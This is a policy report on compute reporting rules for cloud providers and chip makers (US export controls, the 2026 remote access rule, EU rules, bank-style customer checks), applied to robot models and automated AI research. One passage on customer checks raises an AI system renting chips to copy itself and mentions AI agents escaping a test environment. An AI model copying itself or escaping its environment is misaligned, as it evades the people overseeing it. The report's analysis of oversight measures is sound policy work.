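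Under the planned rule for cloud companies, a US provider would have to report any foreign customer that trained a model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Until Commerce came up with a better definition, this meant a model that needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, on a cluster of the size described above. The provider would not have to report American customers, whatever the size of the models they trained.

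The order set a useful precedent for robots by giving a lower reporting threshold to a field where small models matter. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousand times less than for other models, presumably because a fairly small model might help someone design a pathogen. The same threshold for models trained on robot data would have covered GR00T N1 and N1.5, but π0 and Helix would have been slightly below it. However, this duty applied to the developer, who knows what the training data is.

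### The proposals of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the draft rule for cloud companies in January 2024. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) presents an analysis of the rule by Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. The rule would require US cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, keep records, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered transaction", meaning any use of their service by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a model of concern.

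The report would identify the customer and give the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the measures to protect the model's parameters from theft. It would also include information on "training practices". Fist worried that this phrase was too vague, since a French AI laboratory might not want an American competitor to track what it was developing.

The draft was just as vague about which models counted. Fist found no firm technical threshold, except that a model would have at least tens of billions of parameters, so most robot models, including GR00T N1 and N1.7, would have been exempt. ScaleVLA, with its much larger DeepSeek model, would have passed the size test, but it plugs in chargers and has no obvious use in hacking.

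Commerce could also have ordered providers to cut off particular customers, or all customers in a country with many malicious users. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and the restriction would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. Fist thought billing data would help a lot in finding the customers to report, but that anyone who could afford a frontier training run could also afford false papers and shell companies.

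In September 2024, BIS proposed a second draft rule, this time for developers and cluster owners. US companies would have to report every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or acquire a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. BIS would then send each company a list of questions to answer within 30 days. It expected no more than 15 companies to be over the thresholds. BIS had already run a pilot survey, so some companies had answered similar questions before there was a permanent rule.

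President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither draft appears to have become a final rule. Both still had some legal basis after the revocation, because the September draft relied on the Defense Production Act, and the January draft also relied on an order Trump had signed in 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers. The new administration could therefore have finished either one.

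California came closer to asking about purpose with SB 1047, a bill that its legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster of about 100,000 H100s or more. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and "business purpose", and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The state's attorney general could have requested the records. A robot developer with a very large order would therefore have had to tell its cloud company what the chips were for, although it could have answered just "AI research".

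BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences to export AI chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and to export the parameters of some advanced models. A US cloud company could have become an accomplice if a foreign customer trained a model on its chips and took the model to its own country without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model. Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

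### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a company could legally rent chips to a customer it was forbidden to sell them to. For example, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could use one in Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

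Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, offered this service. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it supplied Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that US officials suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China itself. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the next month, and US agents inspected it together with the Singapore police. The government did not need a reporting rule to get the sales records, but it had to know which buyer to ask about.

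The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence. The text of the rule, published as the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The rule has no special provisions for AI that improves itself.

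The main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. US export law defines "knows" broadly. It covers a supplier that is aware of a high probability or deliberately avoids finding out, so a data centre cannot protect itself by not asking who its customers are.

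The duty continues after the sale. A data centre in Japan might buy chips for Japanese customers and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that this change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. The same applies if the American chip is built into a foreign server. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides each application individually.

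To comply, data centres have to check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Chinese group that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore still counts as Chinese. Exporters and foreign factories that make chips for other companies have to make the same checks.

This falls short of the reporting BIS proposed in 2024. A data centre has to identify its customers but does not send BIS a list of them. BIS learns about a customer when the data centre or its supplier applies for a licence, and a data centre that turns away every customer who would require a licence does not need to apply.

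The rule also places a reporting duty directly on sellers. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports to BIS. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If NVIDIA ships chips to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, BIS will learn of it within weeks. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it.

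### How much is 12 million TPP?

"Significant" computing means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how powerful a chip is. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

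With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. A regulator who uses TPP therefore does not need to know the precision of the customer's program. The limit corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could perform the following amount of computing in a month:

760 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

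This is about eleven times the compute used in the main training run of GR00T N1, but far below the 2023 order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach that threshold.

| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| 2023 order, most models: 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 100,000 for a month |
| 2023 order, models trained on biological sequences: 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | about 100 for a month |
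| 2023 order, clusters: 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | about 100,000, for any length of time |
| 2026 rule: 12,000,000 TPP | about 760, for any length of time |

The new limit is easy to apply because a data centre only has to count the chips it makes available to a customer and look up their TPP. But it doesn't take into account how long the chips are rented, so a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would be over the limit, while one that rented 700 for five years would not. The second company could perform more than 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or fifty times as much as 760 chips could in a month.

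How to add chips together is less clear. Chips in "linked" data centres count as one total if the sites share work and copy data between them as a single system. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated clouds and never exceed the limit. Splitting chips this way would be awkward for one large training run but practical for the many small experiments of automated AI research. It is also unclear whether two Chinese customers with 400 chips each count together, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing for both "an entity" and "companies". Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry comment on the limit and the method of adding up chips by the deadline of 19 January 2027.

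### The customer's nationality and one exception

Robot developers often use enough computing power to exceed this limit. NVIDIA used 1,024 H100s for GR00T N1, which come to about 16 million TPP. A data centre in Japan would need a licence to rent that many to a Chinese robot maker, but not to an American one doing the same work.

| Invented customer of a data centre in Japan | Computing rented | Does the data centre need a licence to serve it? |
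|---|---|---|
| Chinese robot developer | 1,024 H100s | Yes |
| Chinese robot developer with newer chips | 256 GB200s, about 10 million TPP | No |
| Chinese shop that only recommends products | 10,000 H100s | No, if it meets the reporting conditions |
| American robot developer | 1,024 H100s | No |
| American company automating its AI research | 100,000 H100s | No |

The second customer could train a model like GR00T N1.7 in five days and stay under the limit. The last customer could be doing the kind of research that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want to slow down.

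A licence application might well mention robots, because officials deciding whether to let a Chinese company use American chips will want to know why it needs them. BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help develop better conventional weapons, so a robot developer with military customers would presumably face difficult questions. But BIS would learn about the robots only because the company was Chinese and so needed a licence.

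The third customer in the table is the exception, because the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a person sees next. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that the computing must be used exclusively for this and that the exemption depends on reports. This rule, which is in force, does distinguish between kinds of computing. BIS considers recommender systems harmless enough to exempt, so somebody has to establish that the customer is running one.

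Recommender systems may be easier to recognise than robot training, because they spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, which leaves an unusual pattern of memory use. A Chinese shop also gains from proving that it only recommends products, and can open its records to the data centre if there is any doubt, whereas a robot developer would gain nothing from proving that it trains robots if the only result was more paperwork.

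The rule also has a gap for chips in the United States. BIS controls the movement of chips to foreign countries and within them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas moves only data across a border, so the new licence requirement does not appear to cover it. The January 2024 draft would have covered that customer, but only for a very large model.

### Chips sold to China itself

Since January 2026, chip makers that want to sell certain chips to China have had to find out about their customers' customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies because it has the same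 TPP as the H100, but the newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

In return, the seller must report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and it may not send China more than half that amount, measured in TPP. If it has delivered two million H200s in the United States, it can export at most one million to China. An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

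The buyer has to explain how it checks its own customers, and the seller passes this on to BIS. If the buyer is a cloud company, the seller must also submit a list of the remote users the buyer expects to have from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is probably the closest thing in US law to a duty on chip makers to report who uses their chips. But the seller gets the names from the Chinese cloud company and has few ways to check them. A cloud company's customers also change constantly, and the certification doesn't require updates to the list after the sale, though BIS could add that requirement to a particular licence.

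BIS expected the change to add 100 applications a year, requiring a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork. That is about 17 minutes per application, which almost certainly does not include the time a cloud company needs to compile a list of its users.

The conditions restrict only dangerous uses. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and that no military user will have remote access. A Chinese company that trained a combat robot on these chips would break the conditions. If it trained a warehouse robot instead, it would comply, and neither the seller nor BIS would have to record that the chips were used for robotics.

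One licence condition could nevertheless create difficulties for robot makers. Unless BIS agrees, neither the cloud company nor its customer may transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to an "end user" whom the licence does not name. A robot that runs such a model on board contains its parameters. Read literally, the condition would require a Chinese robot maker that trained its model on H200s rented from a licensed cloud to have every buyer of its robots named on the licence. BIS probably had in mind companies that pass on language models, and it could interpret "end user" more narrowly. If it did not, the condition would produce a list of who buys Chinese robots, which no rule about robots has done.

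### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap for chips in the United States by extending export controls to remote access. BIS could then require a licence for access wherever the chip is. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had passed the House. The remote access rule already does part of this, but BIS could withdraw it, as it did the AI Diffusion Rule, or a court could find that BIS had exceeded its powers. The bill would make it harder to argue that BIS lacks the power to control remote access. It does not specify what cloud companies must report.

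The version of the Chip Security Act that senators introduced in May 2025 would require a security mechanism in exported chips. It would also require exporters to inform BIS promptly if they had credible evidence that a chip was not at its declared location, or that someone had diverted it to another user or tampered with it. A chip maker that learned from a repair request that its chip was in the wrong country would have to tell BIS, but it would not have to report that the chip was being used to train robots.

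The Senate is considering other proposals, including one to let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China and one to press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chip factories. These proposals continue the same policy of preventing certain parties from obtaining computing power.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the companies that develop AI, which it calls "providers" (the term does not mean compute providers here). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. That is about as much computing as 10,000 H100 chips do in a month. The cloud company that rents out the chips has no matching duty.

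Even a lower limit would not cover most robot models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. GR00T N1 passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but only produces movements. Cosmos 3, which generates video and took roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would probably count as general-purpose, so NVIDIA would have to document how it trained the model, including the compute. The model would still be below the threshold for notifying the Commission. Developers who adapt someone else's model take on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and training a robot on top of a large general model seldom comes near that.

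Europe requires reports from data centres for environmental reasons. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment send annual figures on electricity, water, waste heat and data traffic to a European database. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 760 H100s could draw nearly one megawatt. Almost any site in Europe large enough to matter under the American limit would therefore already be filing these reports. The reports include how much power a site uses but not who rents the machines. A government that wanted to add questions about customers could use the reports to identify which operators to ask.

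China's AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. These duties apply regardless of how much compute is used. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which would ordinarily include a factory that runs robots or a laboratory that uses AI for its own research.

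## How could a reporting scheme be designed, and what would it miss?

The most detailed design for compute reporting is modeled on the checks banks run on their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to find out who is behind every very large order for computing and what the customer wants it for. Unlike the draft federal rule of January 2024, the scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

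### A bank's checks for chip customers

The checks would apply above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used for the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had reached that level. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with less compute.

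The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into FLOP. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the first would come at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to stay near the threshold, since most use far less or far more, and orders this large go through a sales team anyway.

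A reporting threshold based on each customer's running total would count the many small experiments of automated AI research, which a rule based on single training runs misses. But lawmakers would have to limit the total to a set period, because any steady customer would eventually cross the threshold.

The checks are much like those for opening a company bank account. The provider collects the company's registration papers and the names of its directors. It also identifies everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it, records their nationality, home address and identity number, and compares all this with government registers. The customer describes in general terms what the computing is for.

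Most of this would stay in the provider's files. The provider would report only customers that matched a government "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a sanctions list, could not explain where their money came from, or wanted far more computing than developers normally use for leading models. The computing criterion might catch a company rapidly scaling up automated research. None of the suggested profiles mentions robots, so a well-known American robot maker with clear sources of funding could buy as much computing as a leading AI laboratory without being reported.

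Egan and Heim were counting on a US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, to help expose shell companies. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in June 2026 that a March 2025 rule had exempted about 99 percent of the companies that were supposed to register. Cloud companies would now have to do more themselves to identify their customers' owners, although most of those customers have already had to give a bank the same information.

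The checks could also stop an AI system from renting chips so it can copy itself. Egan and Heim raise this possibility, and want providers to make sure that a real legal entity is behind every account. Such an attempt seemed remote in 2023, but less so after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

Reporting rules achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. The number of reports rose sharply after Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 that year. Egan and Heim therefore want serious fines, rewards for whistleblowers, and a new unit in the Commerce Department that understands the industry well enough to notice when a provider is not meeting its obligations.

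### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues go further and would have compute providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules. Suppose an invented company, Tallowmere Robotics, rents chips to train a model for two-armed warehouse robots.

As a securer, the provider protects Tallowmere's model and data from thieves, with guards and locks at the data centre and firewalls on the network. Heim and colleagues think that large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunists, but not persistent, well-funded experts. The provider also protects only the copy in its data centre, while every robot that runs the model on board holds another copy in somebody else's warehouse.

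Record keeping is the easiest role because providers already store most of the information for billing. If one of the robots injured a worker, an investigator could use the records to learn when Tallowmere trained the model and whether the company had done any large retraining since an earlier accident. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers give governments anonymous statistics on how customers use compute. These statistics could show how much computing goes into robotics, but only if customers tell providers what they are doing.

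The verifier compares the customer's account with technical data. The provider could confirm that Tallowmere was training a model rather than running one, and roughly how much compute it used, but not that the model was for a robot. Heim and colleagues think occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for riskier work. A regulator that received a tip could also ask for a specific check.

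Enforcement means refusing or withdrawing service. The provider can close Tallowmere's account immediately, which would stop the next training run there. Robots already in warehouses would keep working because they carry their own model. A robot steered from the data centre would lose its controller, possibly while holding something heavy, so a regulator would have to plan the cut-off with the manufacturer. Providers cannot yet block one dangerous model while leaving the rest of the account open, at least not without looking at the customer's code or data.

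Heim and colleagues suggest in one passage that future thresholds for running AI could depend on how much a system can affect the outside world, for instance through "physical effectors", and on how far it acts without supervision. A warehouse robot would meet both criteria. But they leave the details to later research and do not propose requiring reports on robotics.

### Reporting by amount

A scheme also needs a trigger, the event that makes a provider send a report. The easiest trigger to apply is the amount of compute used, but it is a poor way to find robots because their models are small.

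A threshold low enough to cover models like GR00T N1, about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would also cover anyone who rented 100 H100s for a month, which costs roughly $200,000 at $3 per chip-hour. At the end of 2025, the world had computing power equal to about 16 million working H100s. If each customer rented 100 chips and all of them were in use, 160,000 customers would exceed the threshold every month. The real number would be much lower because a few companies use a large share of the chips. Nearly all the reports would still be about something other than robots.

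Banks must similarly report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million of these reports. GAO found that investigators using FinCEN's search portal had opened only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports from 2014 to 2023.

The $10,000 limit has not changed since 1972, so inflation has extended reporting to transactions of smaller real value. A fixed FLOP threshold would also catch more customers over time as computing gets cheaper. The number of reports also depends heavily on where the limit is set. According to GAO, doubling it would have cut the number of cash reports in 2018 by 65 percent.

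The amount of compute works much better as a trigger for reporting on self-improving AI than on robotic AI. With a high threshold, a regulator would find the companies most able to automate their research and receive few irrelevant reports.

### Reporting what the customer declares

A provider could use its order form to ask whether the customer will train or run AI that controls a machine, and whether AI systems will carry out AI research on the rented chips. Asking would cost almost nothing. The provider would send a report if the customer answered yes to either question. A minimum order size would exempt small projects, such as a student's toy robot arm.

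Tallowmere's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry | How the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Tallowmere Robotics Ltd, Leeds | Registration papers, checked against the companies register |
| Owners | Two founders with 31 percent each, an investment fund with 38 percent | Customer's papers |
| Reason for report | Customer declared robotics work | Order form |
| Declared purpose | Training a model to control two-armed warehouse robots | Order form |
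| Computing | 2,048 H100s for 90 days | Billing records |
| Estimated total | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and at most 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Chip-hours, at 40 and 100 percent utilisation |
| Observed use | Mostly training, which fits the declaration | Network traffic and power draw |
| High-risk profile | No match | Sanctions and export-control lists |
| Not known | Type of training data, number of robots, where they will work | |

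The estimated total is about one-sixteenth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would not have triggered this report. Only the declared purpose connects the report to robotics, and the provider cannot check that purpose.

Most robot makers have little reason to be evasive, since they advertise their robots, and the law could make a false answer an offence. This trigger would therefore probably catch most commercial robot makers. It would be least reliable for a developer with something to hide, such as a contractor secretly working on a weapon.

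A yes-or-no question is too crude for AI research. Anthropic, where AI is already involved in most of the research, would have to answer yes, and its competitors probably would too. The form would need a question about how much of the research AI leads. Only the developer can estimate that, and it could just as well give its estimate directly to the government rather than through a cloud provider or chip maker.

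### Reporting what looks suspicious

A provider could also watch for warning signs and report customers who show them. Egan and Heim's high-risk profiles work partly this way. For robotics, the signs might be simulation software or a steady stream of video from many machines. But even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag companies that don't make robots.

American banks have used this kind of trigger for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is breaking the law. FinCEN received 4.8 million such reports from banks and other businesses in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

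Investigators seem to follow up on only a small share of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* describes a survey of 19 large American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept count, a median of 4 percent of reports led to questions from law enforcement. On these figures, roughly one alert in 600 led to a question. This may understate how often reports are used, because an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank that wrote it. The institute also represents banks, which would like lighter rules.

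Official figures also suggest that most reports go unused. People under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in 20,132 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, equal to 0.4 percent of all those filed that year. But the figures are incomplete, because 464 agencies can search FinCEN's data and nobody publishes a total for all of them.

Reports to FinCEN are much more useful once an investigation has begun. Only 11.7 percent of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 started with one, but in 88.6 percent of them FinCEN held at least one report connected with the main suspect, including routine cash reports. For compute, this favours good records that investigators can search, rather than a constant stream of warnings.

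Banks report too much because failing to report a criminal can cost them far more than filing a needless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. Thomson Reuters describes banks as inclined to "file rather than miss something", and warns that AI agents will soon help them file even more. A lawyer at Adams & Reese who has seen how investigators use the reports says many described unusual but lawful behaviour. Banks also find it hard to learn from their mistakes because, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks.

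In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators issued guidance on suspicious activity reports, and a Treasury official said that reports should help investigators without "overwhelming the system with noise". The law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), explains that a bank need not report a customer as suspicious just because a transaction is close to $10,000. The following April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. Compute providers could likewise treat Egan and Heim's warnings at 50 and 80 percent as a reason to talk to the customer without filing a report.

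There are far fewer cloud companies than banks, so they would file far fewer reports, but they would have the same incentive to over-report. A cloud company that faced a large fine for overlooking a robot developer would probably report every customer that ran a simulator.

Banks report customers they suspect of a crime, but training a robot is legal, so better detection would not give cloud providers and chip makers a crime to report. Requiring reports based on suspicion makes sense only for offences, such as making a false declaration or hiding a sanctioned company behind another name.

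### Reporting when a regulator asks

Banks also answer direct questions from the authorities. An agency with credible evidence that someone is involved in terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask banks whether they hold an account for that person. FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 people and organisations. Nearly 13,900 financial institutions took part and found 64,259 matches, about nine for each name.

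A regulator could do the same with compute, and would have far fewer companies to ask. The Commerce Department did something similar in 2025, when it asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to Megaspeed. After an accident with a Tallowmere robot, the regulator could ask every large cloud company for its records on Tallowmere. Nobody would have to identify robotics work from power readings. Providers already keep most of these records, though the law would have to specify for how long.

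A regulator makes such a request after something has gone wrong, and it has to know whom to ask about. Spot checks on randomly chosen large customers could find a few developers the regulator had never heard of, but would also mean questioning many others for no reason.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it wrongly catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | The largest AI developers, but almost no robot developers | Thousands of ordinary AI customers, if the threshold is low enough for robots | Low, since billing records supply most of the data |
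| Customer's declaration | Developers who answer honestly | Small or harmless projects, unless there is a minimum order | Very low |
| Warning signs | Some customers who hide their owners or purpose | Mostly lawful customers | High, because staff must review every alert |
| Regulator's request | Any customer the regulator can name | Very few | Low, mainly storage and staff to answer |

Banks' compliance spending gives some idea of what staff reviews cost. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on all their anti-money-laundering work, of which suspicious activity reports are only a part.

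For robots, a declaration backed by requests from a regulator looks like the most workable combination, because neither requires the provider to recognise the work from outside. For self-improving AI, it makes more sense to start with the amount of compute, which identifies the few companies with enough chips, and then question those companies directly.

### Who owns the chips

All four triggers depend on someone other than the developer running the data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers and their parent companies had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

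| Company | H100 equivalents | Mostly owned or rented? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Owned |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Owned |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | probably more than 1 million | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Owned |

These figures overlap, because Google rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide.

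A rule that covered only rented chips would miss those that companies keep for their own use. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which leaves some 2.5 million H100 equivalents for itself. Meta has 2.3 million, and xAI has about 550,000 in its two main data centres. Together these come to about 5.35 million, more than a quarter of the world total.

Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme should include companies that use their own chips, and think the president would probably have to grant new powers for it. Heim and colleagues would include these companies so that none could leave the scheme by calling its computing internal, although each would only be confirming its own figures.

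Some robot developers rent computing and others own it. Figure rents from Nscale, while Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot, owns enough AI chips for Epoch AI to estimate their number. A company that owns chips can also become a provider. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Under a reporting scheme, xAI would have to report on Anthropic.

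Chip makers could help fill this gap, since they sell to companies that never rent from a cloud. Outsiders know little about who has bought which chips. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed either number, and Epoch AI has to work from analysts' estimates, company accounts and NVIDIA's remarks to investors.

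A regulator could learn much of this from NVIDIA's sales records. A report on its five largest customers alone would have covered slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. To cover the rest, the regulator would also need records from the distributors through which NVIDIA often sells.

### Foreign providers, small models and robots' own chips

A national scheme also misses providers beyond the country's reach. Egan and Heim thought this would matter less for the United States, because American companies owned most of the world's large data centres. But the US government would receive no reports on Huawei's AI chips or on NVIDIA chips smuggled into mainland China. Epoch AI assigns all of the Huawei chips to customers in China, and it does not estimate the number of smuggled NVIDIA chips. This is a serious gap for robotics, since AgiBot and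 many of its competitors are Chinese.

Egan and Heim hope other countries would eventually join. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. Members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries whose safeguards are too weak. A similar body for compute could persuade allies to collect the same information. China would have less reason to take part in a scheme that began as a way to enforce American export controls.

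Egan and Heim leave out small models on purpose. They acknowledge that some could help with chemical or biological weapons, but argue that monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce more information than a government could use. Most robot models are small enough to be exempt.

The scheme does not cover the chip inside a robot. Once the chip is installed, the robot's manufacturer and owner are best placed to know what the robot does.

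### Asking the robot makers

A government could seek information from the firms that build robots instead of from cloud companies. The European Union will soon do something similar under its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, machines must meet the regulation's requirements before a company sells them or puts them into service. The regulation therefore also covers a manufacturer that builds robots for its own factory.

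The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these categories, which include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. They also include machines with built-in systems of this kind, although the assessor examines only those systems.

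Both categories apply only if the AI performs a safety function. Suppose Tallowmere's robot uses a trained model to pick up boxes, and an ordinary laser scanner cuts the power when a person comes too close. Tallowmere could probably certify that robot itself. If a trained model decided whether the object ahead was a person and whether to stop, the company would probably need an assessor. The law could therefore treat two robots differently even if their models cost the same to train. That is reasonable for a law about injuries, but it doesn't help a government count the robots that use AI.

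It is also unclear what "self-evolving" means. It could refer only to machines that keep learning after they are sold, like the factory robots from Walden Robotics. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that it also covers models whose training has finished, because the unpredictable behaviour that regulators worry about comes from the training. Intertek would gain business from this broader interpretation, but the argument is sensible, because a robot can misjudge a situation whether or not it is still learning. The narrower interpretation would exempt most current robot models.

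Under a deal described in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, machinery no longer falls directly under the EU's AI Act where the Act overlaps with the machinery rules. The European Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. The European Parliament has also postponed the AI Act's requirements for safety components in products until 2 August 2028. Assessors will therefore have to judge self-evolving machines for about a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

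This approach covers much of what compute reporting misses. It applies regardless of how little compute the developer used, who owned the data centre or whether the robot carries its own chip, and a Chinese manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe has to comply. However, the assessor sees a robot only after much of its development is over, and the rules do not cover robots that never come to Europe. They also do not cover an AI system that does research in a data centre, because it does not count as a machine under the regulation.

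A regulator could combine the two approaches by asking each robot maker who trained its model and on whose chips. That would add a line or two to the paperwork, and the regulator would then know which provider to ask for records. Many robot makers would have to get the answer from the company that supplied their model.

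## What would reporting cost in privacy and confidentiality?

Suppose a cloud company tells a regulator that Tallowmere, a fictional maker of warehouse robots, has rented 2,048 chips for 90 days. The record contains no personal information, but it would be useful to a competitor because it suggests that a new model is about three months away. Searching every customer's work for signs of robotics would do a different kind of harm, because most of the customers searched would have nothing to do with robots.

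### People, companies and bystanders

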